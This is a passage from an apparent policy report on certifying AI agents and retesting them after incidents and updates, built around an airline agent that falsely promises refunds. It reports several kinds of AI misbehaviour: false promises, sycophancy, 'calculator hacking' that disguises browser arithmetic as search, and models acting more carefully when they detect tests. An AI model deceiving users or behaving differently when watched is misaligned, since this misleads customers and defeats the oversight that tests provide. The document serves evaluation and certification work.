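- the original conversation, with the lookup timing out as it did before
- reworded versions, some of them angry, vague or badly spelled
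- the same request in the other languages that the airline's customers use
- longer conversations, in which the passenger asks about the refund after 20 messages about baggage
- harmless look-alikes, such as a passenger who is entitled to a refund and asks while the lookup is working

Long conversations need separate tests because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The look-alikes test for over-refusal. An agent that refuses to discuss refunds at all would pass every other test in the family, but it would be useless to a passenger whose flight the airline has cancelled. The tester should therefore report both the share of false promises and the share of legitimate requests that the agent handled properly.

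A changed system prompt needs particular care. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports experiments in which well-meant additions to a prompt helped some kinds of behaviour and harmed others. The test family can detect such trade-offs only near the original fault, so the tester also has to sample the agent's other work. The tester should keep using the family after the first pass. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, recommends replaying representative failures whenever the model, its tools or its knowledge changes.

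### Why some of the tests should stay hidden

A provider that knows all the tests can fit its repair to them, even without meaning to. An engineer who adjusts the system prompt until every failing example passes may end up with a prompt that works for those examples and few others. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that targeted training can raise a model's score on a known benchmark while making the model less useful to real users.

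The certification body can guard against this by giving the provider half the tests in the family and keeping the other half hidden. Suppose the repaired agent fails none of 1,000 visible tests and 12 of 1,000 hidden ones. If the repair worked equally well on both halves, all 12 failures would fall among the hidden tests only about once in 4,000 times (0.5^12). The provider has almost certainly fixed the agent's behaviour on the visible tests but left part of the underlying fault.

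Tests don't stay hidden for long, because the agent usually runs on the provider's servers, which log every test. The certification body can send its tests from ordinary customer accounts, and the terms of the certificate can forbid training on the tests. The body will still have to replace them regularly, as *Evaluation Blindness* recommends for benchmarks in general.

Secrecy also makes faults hard to repair, because an engineer who learns only that 12 tests failed can't easily tell what to fix. The certification body could release the failed tests with the agent's answers and write new tests for the next round, which is more work but much more useful to the engineer.

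### How many trials a fix needs

Suppose the certification body wants 95% confidence that the repaired agent makes a false promise in fewer than one in 1,000 refund conversations with a timeout. At 5,000 such conversations a day, that rate would still allow up to five false promises a day, compared with the 65 to 155 the airline could expect before the repair.

If the agent must pass every trial, the number of trials, *n*, is 2,995, from the same formula as the 3/*n* bound. If the tester allows one failure, the chance of seeing either none or one has to be at most 5%:

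0.999^*n* + *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05

and *n* rises to about 4,740.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that an agent that fails once in 10,000 trials will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 97% |

The last column shows the reason to allow a failure in the test. An agent ten times better than the requirement still has about a one in four chance of failing the shortest test. Its provider would then look for a problem it had already fixed well enough.

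The tester has to choose the row before starting. Suppose she plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and then continues to 4,740, hoping to see no more. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly one in 1,000 would pass this two-stage test about 7.6% of the time, not 5%.

The figures also depend on the trials being independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent samples of the airline's traffic. If the tester runs 60 prompts 50 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is only 0.1, a standard correction divides the 3,000 trials by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, leaving the equivalent of about 510 independent trials. Running 3,000 different prompts once each would give her the equivalent of nearly 3,000.

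### What a failure during testing should cost

These calculations treat the repaired agent as if nobody had tested it before. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked whether that is strict enough. Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down).

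They used Bayesian statistics and started from complete ignorance, treating every failure rate, *p*, between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, the probability that *p* is below 0.001 is

1 − 0.999^(*n* + 1)

This reaches 99% at 4,602 demands. If the software fails before then, engineers must find and repair the fault, and the natural rule is to start the same test again from zero. This rule is less strict than it sounds, because the new test ignores the earlier failure as well as the demands the software handled correctly. Even software that nobody ever repaired would eventually pass if the testers restarted often enough.

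Littlewood and Wright propose counting every demand, including those before the failure. With one failure, the software needs 6,635 demands in total. They also considered a requirement stated as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. This again takes 4,602 demands if the software never fails, but 9,229 in total if it fails once.

| Demand on which the software first fails | Further demands, to bound the failure rate | Further demands, to predict the next 46 |
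|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the requirement in the middle column, a late failure makes the next test shorter than the first, whereas the prediction always makes it longer. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction for this reason, and because it is closer to what a regulator wants to know. Someone who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below a limit still doesn't know how high the rate might be if it is above the limit.

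They assume that the repaired software is no more reliable than before, because the fault may have caused only a tiny part of the software's unreliability. However, they acknowledge that their model does not cover repairs that introduce a new and worse fault.

The starting assumption that every failure rate is equally likely may also be too generous, and an assessor might not believe it. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) let the assessor state only how likely the rate is to fall within each of three ranges, then calculate the worst case consistent with those statements. In one of their examples, the 4,602 demands become 46,861, and the total with one failure rises from 9,229 to 52,320. With some other choices of range, no amount of further testing is enough after a single failure.

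A certification body can use the main idea straight away: failures before a repair should count, and an early failure should lengthen the next test. But several of the assumptions fit a language model poorly:

- **Realistic demands.** The utility had a simulator that produced demands representative of real ones. Most tests of AI agents don't have this property.
- **Clear failures.** Everyone accepted that testers could tell whether the reactor software had handled a demand correctly. People and AI judges often disagree about whether an agent's answer was acceptable.
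- **Independence.** The shutdown demands were far apart, while an agent's conversations may share a prompt, a user or a broken tool. Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.
- **Local repairs.** An engineer can often find the faulty line of code and remove it. Retraining may only make a failure rarer, and it changes the rest of the model as well, which makes the missing case of a bad repair much more important.

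Heavy use also makes failures harder to rule out. After 4,602 trials without a failure, the same formula gives an agent with 10 million conversations a day a 0.05% chance of a failure-free next day. A certificate for such an agent has to state a tolerable failure rate for each kind of harm. If no rate is tolerable, the provider needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a payment system that rejects unauthorised refunds.

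### Tests that models recognise and tests from real traffic

A repaired model may also behave better in a test because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. If a repair taught the model to be careful only when it detects a test, the model would pass the whole family of tests, including the hidden half.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how obvious the tests are. GPT-5.2 was given transcripts of its own work and asked which were tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly simple, such as exam-style questions. In 1% to 27% of cases, depending on the alignment test, the model also mentioned in its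 reasoning that somebody might be testing it. It did so in about 0.02% of real conversations.

A test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares test transcripts with Claude Code use by the institute's staff to separate two causes of suspicion. If the task itself seems artificial, the model may be equally suspicious when a real user sets it the same task, so the test is still a fair guide to real use. If the test environment causes the suspicion, the result may not carry over.

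Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid most of these clues by building tests from real traffic. They take a random sample of past conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. An AI grader counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The new model's awareness of being tested stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use.

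When a kind of misbehaviour changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84% of the time. Where the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. But in the one study where they committed to their forecasts before looking at the results, for GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

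The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real service. The refund case would have the same problem, since a simulation in which the lookup always works would never trigger the fault. Williams and colleagues have since built a tool simulator that can reproduce the failures in the original session, including temporary ones. In programming tasks, a model asked to identify the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

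This suggests a good final test of a repair for a certification body. The airline would draw several thousand recent refund conversations, including all those with a timeout, and have the repaired agent answer them again. Most companies have far less traffic than OpenAI, but testing a repair to a narrow fault requires only the relevant conversations. An outsider without access to the logs could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, though it would be little help for an airline agent because it contains chats rather than bookings. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data.

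Past traffic still can't reveal a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, or one that arises only from the new version's new abilities. For such gaps, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* sensibly advises claiming no more than the most realistic stage of testing has shown. The next stage is a partial release, for which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and reversing it if the results get worse. For an agent with 10 million conversations a day, 5% is 500,000. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would happen about five times a day, but if only one affected customer in a hundred complains, the company would wait about 20 days for the first complaint. A partial release this short therefore works only if the company also searches the logs.

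### One test, a full retest or a new standard

A confirmed report should always lead to a family of tests for the agent that failed. Those tests are enough if the cause is local, the repair is narrow and the agent passes the hidden tests. The refund case would qualify if the airline added a check that blocks promises after a failed lookup, because the check would not affect other conversations.

A full retest, covering every kind of harm in the certificate, makes sense after retraining, because nobody can predict which other behaviour will have changed. It also makes sense if the agent repeatedly fails the hidden tests, which suggests that the provider doesn't understand the fault. It is necessary if the investigation finds that the original tests were unsound, for example because they ran on a different build from the one customers use. In that case, the agent's earlier passes are no longer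 good evidence for any part of the certificate, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Changes to a system prompt are harder to classify. A single instruction about length reduced the quality of Claude's code, but a full round of outside testing after every new sentence would be excessive. The holder could instead run the full set of automated tests after each change and send the results to the certification body, which would call in outside testers only if a result got worse.

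The standard should change when a report reveals a kind of failure that no test covers and that other agents could plausibly share. The GPT-4o update met both conditions, because OpenAI's launch tests did not measure sycophancy and other developers also train their models on users' approval. The certification body can check the second condition with little effort by running the new family of tests on ten other certified agents. If they all pass, the tests can apply only to the agent that failed. If several fail, the body should add the tests to the standard, and if the harm is serious, it should inform every certificate holder immediately instead of waiting for the next quarterly revision.

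If a standard gains tests after every incident and never loses any, certification will become too expensive for small companies. The certification body could move tests that no agent has failed for a year into a pool and draw a random sample from it in each round of certification. The published standard should describe each kind of failure but leave out the test prompts, which might otherwise end up in the training data of the next model to be certified.

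## Certifying a model that changes after it was tested

Once the airline has changed its agent to stop it making false promises about refunds, it is running a different agent from the one the certification body tested. If the certificate covers only the tested version, the fix invalidates it, which gives the airline a reason not to fix the fault. A certificate that covers the product by name stays valid after the fix, but it also stays valid if the airline swaps in a new model that nobody has tested.

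A useful certificate has to permit some changes and require a new assessment after others. The certification body also needs a way to check that a change was as small as the provider said.

### Retesting on fixed dates

The simplest rule is to retest on fixed dates, whether or not the model has changed, as AIUC-1 does at least every three months. This works even if nobody tells the certification body about a change. But an agent that changes every two weeks goes through six or seven versions between rounds of tests, and the testers see only one of them. A provider that knows the date can also hold back a risky update until the round is over.

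An agent that hasn't changed still needs occasional retesting, because attackers find new methods and customers find new uses. Retesting on fixed dates is a sensible minimum, but a second rule is needed to require retesting in response to changes.

### Retesting after a named event

Companies that write aircraft software use other software to check it, and a fault in the checking tool could let a dangerous error through. The aviation standard DO-330 sets out how to qualify such tools and when a company has to do it again. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases:

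| What has changed | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| Only the environment in which the tool runs | Show that the new environment is equivalent, or requalify the tool |
| The tool itself | Requalify the parts that an impact analysis identifies as affected |

The importance of a change depends on whether it alters the link between the tool's output and the safety objective that the output supports, not on the size of the change. One new sentence in an airline agent's system prompt can therefore matter more than a complete rewrite of its billing code.

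Under DO-330, a qualification also lapses unless the company shows that it still holds. Zietsman wants the same default for the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts. None of the 34 documents he sampled gave a date or event that should trigger a review.

A certificate can become outdated without any event. Zietsman gives the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, whose safety case assumes perfect sensors and cooperative aircraft nearby. If those assumptions fail, the safety case fails too, even if the software hasn't changed. Similarly, an airline's certificate might assume that passengers write in English, and it would lose much of its value if the airline started selling tickets in Brazil.

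The impact analysis transfers badly to AI. An engineer can trace which functions of an ordinary program depend on a changed line of code, but nobody can do this for a retrained language model. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) tried to predict which decisions outside an update's intended area would change. Predictions based on a description of the update, or on similarity to its training data, scored between 0.42 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Predictions based on a short trial run of the training usually scored 0.85 to 0.96. A provider therefore has to run a changed model to learn what the change affected, because a written analysis predicts this about as well as guessing.

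### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt.

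This rule is awkward for repairs. Suppose users report that a certified recruitment system rejects older applicants, and the provider retrains it. On a literal reading, the retraining is a substantial modification because it was unplanned and affects compliance, even though it improves compliance. The provider would therefore need a new assessment to correct the fault.

The exemption could solve this, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of a planned change has to be. If "improve fairness" is enough, almost any retraining is exempt, but if the provider has to name the exact fault, no repair made in response to a report will qualify. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The rules for high-risk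 systems do not apply yet, so there is time to settle how much detail is required.

### Predetermined change control plans in the US

American regulators have a more detailed version of the same idea. The FDA's system was built for devices that stay largely the same after approval, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

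| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, its expected effect on performance, how often it will happen, and whether every device will get it |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks fixed in advance, release the update and inform users |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks |

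The FDA's August 2025 edition replaced this text but kept the three parts.

Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer should provide a short list of specific changes that it can test. The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails its tests because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the device without one may be illegal.

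The protocol should also compare each new version with both the original device and the version it replaces. This rule is valuable for certificates because small losses can add up. If each update is compared only with its predecessor and may lose up to one percentage point of accuracy, five updates that each lose 0.9 points will all pass, and the device will be 4.5 points less accurate than the one the FDA approved.

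Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has had such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in the retraining. The developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

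Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of these plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would hear about an update. The researchers could not identify why other manufacturers had no plan. One possible reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes the same limitation in the EU's proposal to introduce such plans for medical devices. Many manufacturers may also prefer not to change the model. *AEGIS*, a proposal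 for monitoring medical AI, notes that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation.

An AI agent's provider can predict the kinds of repair it will make, even without knowing which faults customers will report. The airline's plan could allow the agent to be changed so that it blocks an action after a failed lookup, provided that the repaired agent passes a new family of tests. The plan should not cover replacing the underlying model. Similarly, the FDA's plans don't permit unrestricted model replacement, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

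### Declared change envelopes

The EU's exemption and the FDA's plans both assume that somebody can show that an update changed only what the provider declared. Usama and Qadir know of no earlier method that does this for language models. In November 2026 they proposed one, the declared change envelope:

1. Before training, the developer defines the area in which the update is meant to change decisions. The definition can be a rule, or a description that a fixed AI judge applies.
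2. The developer publishes a hash of the definition. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any later alteration to the file would produce a different code.
3. After training, the old and new versions process the same sample of real inputs, none of which played a part in the training.
4. A tester sets aside the inputs inside the declared area and counts how often the two versions decide differently on the rest.

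Any decision that changes outside the declared area counts as leakage:

leakage = changed decisions outside the area / all decisions outside the area

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are inside the area the update was meant to change. The update changes 40 decisions inside the area and 19 outside it, so the leakage is 19/950, or 2%. A test that allowed changes in at most 5% of all conversations would reject this update because it changed 5.9% of them, even though 40 of the 59 changes, or 68%, are where the developer intended.

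The developer has to commit to the area before seeing what changed, or it could define the area to fit the changes. It could also declare an area so large that nothing is outside it, so the certificate must state how much of the traffic the area covers.

The test only compares two versions, so nobody has to judge which answers are right, and large samples are practical. The tester can also check the result after every input and stop once the evidence is sufficient, using a series of bets much like those for finding patterns in reports. The stake starts at 1. If ε is the highest acceptable leakage and *q* is a guess at the true leakage, each unchanged decision multiplies the stake by (1 − *q*)/(1 − ε), and each changed decision multiplies it by *q*/ε.

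With ε at 5% and *q* at 2.5%, the multipliers are 1.026 and 0.5. If the true leakage is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.95 × 1.026 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 1

so the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester certifies the update if it does. An update with a true leakage of 1% would typically get there after about 160 inputs. The real test spreads the stake over several values of *q*, since nobody knows the leakage in advance.

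In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, an ordinary 95% bound recalculated after every five inputs wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, compared with 3.3% for the betting test.

### How far updates leak

Usama and Qadir tried the method on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They counted the answer letter a model ranked highest as its decision. They trained two openly published models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on medical questions, on legal questions, and on a policy of filing science and technology news under business. Then they repeated the training with "anchoring", which penalises the new version for departing from the old one.

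| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the area | Leakage | Share of all changes that were inside the area | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22% | 9.9% | 34% | 1.4% |
| Qwen, legal | 24% | 9.5% | 24% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 24% | 21.8% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Llama, medical | 24% | 15.9% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Llama, legal | 36% | 15.6% | 22% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 25% | 30.5% | 8% | 2.0% |

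Across all models and repeated runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changes caused by ordinary medical, legal and policy updates fell inside the declared area. Chance variation explains little of the change outside it, because rerunning the unchanged models with the questions grouped differently altered less than 1% of decisions.

Accuracy scores hid most of this. Qwen's medical update raised its overall accuracy on other subjects by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. The switches nearly cancelled out in the average, but a user who relied on an answer that became wrong was still worse off.

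In the policy update's training examples, science news was always option D and business news was always option C. When the model's decisions on unrelated questions changed, over 80% of them moved to C, so it had partly learned to prefer a letter. Shuffling the options reduced the leakage to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama. A repair to the airline's agent could fail in the same way, for example by teaching it to turn away anyone who mentions a fare.

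### Anchoring an update to the old model

Anchoring adds a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = task loss + β × average KL(old model, new model)

The task loss measures how badly the model does on the new task. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, averaged here over a sample of ordinary prompts. β sets the strength of the penalty. The method uses the old model's answers, so it doesn't need correct ones.

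Anchoring works because it controls KL divergence outside the declared area, which leakage closely tracked across 256 trained versions (a rank correlation of 0.94). Shorter training, smaller updates and mixing in old examples either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. With anchoring, all six updates in the table could be certified at 5% leakage after 200 to 1,750 inputs. They passed again when Usama and Qadir retrained them and tested them on held-out questions. Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters gave similar results.

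However, Mistral-7B could not be certified in most runs of the test, and neither could an update that inserted 400 false facts into Llama. Anchoring also reduced the small benefit of Qwen's medical update, which improved its medical answers by 2.8 points without anchoring and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with it. The anchoring prompts had to have the same format as the traffic that the developer wanted to protect. Multiple-choice prompts gave much less protection on questions that the model had to answer in its own words.

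Some updates did not need anchoring. When the model was already good at maths, reinforcement learning on maths problems changed only 0.8% to 2.0% of its answers to multiple-choice questions. But it also changed the substance of about one in ten short factual answers, roughly twice the normal variation.

### Why chat resists certification

Certification did not work on open-ended chat. A computer answers several requests in one batch, and a different batch very slightly changes the rounding in its calculations. This can change a word, and in a long answer one different word leads to others. When Usama and Qadir changed only the batching, an AI judge found that the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's had changed. An unchanged model would therefore fail a 5% limit, and no update passed. Anchoring still reduced the effect of the medical updates, which altered 24% and 32% of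 responses with anchoring and 42% and 51% without it. Usama and Qadir did not check the judge against human readers, so these percentages are rough.

They suggest, but did not test, reducing each response to a decision. For the airline's agent, the categories could be "granted a refund", "refused", "passed to staff" and "other". The categories would have to cover promises as well as actions, or they would miss the false refund promises. The tester would also need to run the unchanged agent twice to see how often its decisions differ between runs.

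Even a valid certificate at 5% allows up to about 500,000 changed decisions a day for an agent that holds 10 million conversations a day, nearly all of them outside the declared area. The limits for successive updates also add up. After 20 updates at 5% each, they total 100%, so the certificates together no longer limit how far the agent has moved from the original.

An update can have low average leakage and still change most answers in a small area. One anchored update to Qwen leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of answers on topics close to the facts it had edited. Usama and Qadir recommend separate certificates for the groups of inputs that matter most, which for an airline might include questions from passengers with medical needs. Tests for serious harms are still needed, because the leakage test doesn't distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones.

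### Checking whether the new version is worse

Leakage also counts improvements, so somebody has to judge a new version's answers to find out whether it is worse. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, September 2026) shows how to do this with far fewer human judgements. Its method, DISCERN, runs both versions on the same inputs and has people judge only a sample of the cases where the two answers differ. When the answers are the same, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the case can't affect the difference in accuracy.

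Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 300 of 10,000 inputs. Even if the new version is wrong in every disagreement, its accuracy on that sample can't have fallen by more than 3 percentage points. A certification body that tolerates a fall of 5 points therefore hardly needs human judgements, but one that tolerates only 1 point needs people to check some of the 300. If they check them all and find that only the old version was right in 140, only the new one in 130, and neither in 30, accuracy on the sample has fallen by 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 points.

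Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of old and new models, mostly small classifiers but including language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of the tests of harmless updates needed no human judgements. When the versions disagreed too often for that, the median test needed 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 for a method that judged every input. In the main experiment, DISCERN caught 98.6% of updates that had lost at least 2 points of accuracy and raised no false alarms.

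The type of update was a poor predictor of the harm. Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely had almost no effect on accuracy, while another compression method lowered it by a median of 14 points. An engineer might reasonably have expected both to be safe.

DISCERN would pass an update that rewrote a tenth of a model's legal answers, as long as the gains and losses balanced. Usama and Qadir's test would flag that update, but it would also flag one whose only effect outside its intended area was to correct mistakes. A certification body should therefore use the leakage test to find where behaviour changed and human judgements to decide whether the changes were good, though neither method covers open-ended chat.

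DISCERN also requires that cases be chosen for judging without regard to how they turned out. If conversations reach the judges because customers complained about them, the sample contains too many bad answers and the statistical guarantee no longer holds. Complaints should inform the investigation and new tests, while versions should be compared on a separate random sample.

### Changes that nobody announces

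All of these methods work only if somebody knows an update has happened. A provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name, and the airline may learn of it only from its customers. Sometimes even the provider doesn't know that its model's behaviour has changed, as when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

A version identifier should therefore cover everything that affects the agent's behaviour, including the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and the software that runs the model. The provider and the airline could each calculate a hash of their own parts and record both hashes with every conversation. The certificate would list the hashes it covers, so an investigator could see at once whether a reported failure came from a certified version. For devices that must carry an identifier, the FDA already requires a new one for each new version.

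A hash changes completely even when somebody only corrects a spelling mistake, so it can't show how much the agent has changed. An outsider also can't confirm that the provider's servers are running the files the provider hashed.

Holders should also have to notify the certification body of changes. UL Solutions asks for notice before a material change, but a holder may not regard one new sentence in a system prompt as material. It would be safer to require an automatic notice, with the date and a short description, whenever the identifier changes. Planned changes would need notice before release. Emergency repairs could go live first, with notice within 24 hours, so that a dangerous tool doesn't stay connected while the holder waits for a reply. The airline can report only the changes it knows about, so its contract with the provider would need the same terms.

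An outside test can check whether these notices are complete. Usama and Qadir mention "model equality testing", which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2025 to find out whether an online service is running a particular model. In a simple version, a tester would ask the agent 1,000 questions with short, definite answers on the day of certification. She would ask them again the next day to measure how much the answers normally vary, then repeat them every week.

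Usama and Qadir's figures suggest how sensitive this could be. Different batching changed about seven in 1,000 of Qwen's multiple-choice answers, while the medical update changed about 100 in 1,000 on other subjects. If seven changes a week is normal, chance alone would produce 17 or more about once in 1,000 weeks. An airline's agent would probably vary more, because it writes its own answers and looks up live data, so the tester would have to set a higher limit.

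The questions should go through the same channel customers use and include topics that matter for the certificate, because a change that affects only refunds will not show up in answers about baggage. If the answers change, the agent is no longer the one that was certified, and the certificate holder should have to explain what changed. The change alone is not evidence of harm, since every useful update changes some answers.

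### Which change should lead to which retest

The table below combines the rules and experiments in this section with the earlier discussion of repairs. No standards body has published it. If a change fits several rows, the strictest row applies. Each comparison should include both the most recent version and the last fully tested version, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

| Change | Retest |
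|---|---|
| No known change | The regular round on fixed dates, and a weekly check that the agent is still the same |
| Return to a version that the certificate covers | The same check, plus any tests built from incidents since then |
| Tool or feature removed | Requests that used it, including legitimate ones; this can follow the release |
| Filter added or tightened | The behaviour it should block, and harmless requests that look similar |
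| System prompt changed | The full set of automated tests, and a comparison of decisions on recent traffic |
| Model compressed, or moved to different hardware | A comparison of decisions by every route that customers use, with people judging a sample of the disagreements |
| Narrow retraining in a declared area | The leakage test outside the area, human judgements inside it, and all tests for serious harms |
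| Broad retraining or a new underlying model | A full retest |
| New tool, permission or use | A new assessment of everything the agent can now do |
| Same agent, but new kinds of customer or a new language | Tests drawn from the new traffic |
| Unannounced change found by an outside test | A full retest, unless the holder shows that another row applies |

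## Deciding whether a certificate stands

Once an investigator has confirmed that the airline's agent makes false promises about refunds, the certification body has to decide what happens to the certificate while the airline repairs the agent. Buyers don't see the logs, replays or retests, so a change in the certificate's status may be their only sign that anything went wrong.

### Six possible decisions

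| Decision | Meaning | When it would fit the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The certificate continues unchanged | The log shows that the agent never made the promise |
| Keep with a public notice | The certificate continues, and its public entry describes the problem | The failure is rare, and the airline honours every false promise until it has a repair |
| Narrow the scope | The certificate no longer covers a particular use, tool or setting | The airline stops the agent from handling refunds |
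| Suspend | The certificate is invalid until the holder meets stated conditions | The agent invents answers whenever any tool fails, and the airline has not contained the problem |
| Withdraw | The certificate ends, and the holder has to apply for a new one | The airline hid the complaints, or cannot repair the agent |
| Restore | A suspended or narrowed certificate regains its full effect | The repaired agent has passed its retest |

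Because the certificate is voluntary, an airline can keep running the same agent after any of these decisions, even if it loses the certificate. By contrast, a manufacturer can't legally sell a drug once a regulator has suspended its licence. Passengers therefore benefit only if somebody reacts to the decision. For example, the airline might disconnect the agent to get its certificate back, or its insurer might refuse to cover an uncertified agent.

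After narrowing the scope, the certification body should send the agent a few refund requests to check that the airline has really blocked them.

### What the existing rules require

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. Those that certify management systems, as under ISO/IEC 42001, follow a separate standard. If a certification body establishes that a product no longer meets the requirements, it must decide how to respond. The standard's examples are continuing the certificate under conditions such as closer surveillance, reducing its scope, suspending it, or withdrawing it. The evidence can come from surveillance or any other source, so a passenger's report can start the process.

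After suspending a certificate, the certification body must tell the holder how to end the suspension. It must also correct its public information so that nobody thinks the product is certified. Holders can appeal, and the people who decide the appeal must not have worked on the certification.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, certificate holders must also keep a record of complaints about whether the product meets the requirements, and show it to the certification body on request. The body could ask for this record every month, or require in its own terms that holders send serious complaints without being asked.

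The EU AI Act has similar rules for notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries designate to assess high-risk systems. Under *Article 44* (European Commission), a certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for sensitive uses such as biometrics. If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must respond proportionately and give its reasons, and its decision must be open to appeal.

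Allowing time to correct a fault is sensible when the fault does little damage, but the agent may keep failing until the deadline. A short first deadline for containing the fault, as with flaw reports, would limit the damage. A more serious weakness is that the body can act only once it "finds" that the system falls short. Read literally, this means a strong but unconfirmed signal does not justify even a temporary restriction.

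Under Article 73, providers will report serious incidents to national authorities, but the notified body has the power to suspend the certificate. Notified bodies do have to tell the authority that supervises them about every restriction, suspension and withdrawal, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*. For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, providers will assess their own systems, so there will be no outside certificate to suspend.

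### What happened to California's SB 813

California considered a law that would have connected incident reports to certificates. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the version of March 2025, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. To qualify, an organisation needed a plan that covered:

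- how developers would disclose incident reports and newly detected risks to it
- how long a certificate would last, and which updates would require a new one
- how it would deal with developers that stopped complying after certification

The organisation also had to decertify any model that no longer met its requirements. If a certified model caused significant harm, the attorney general could revoke the organisation's designation.

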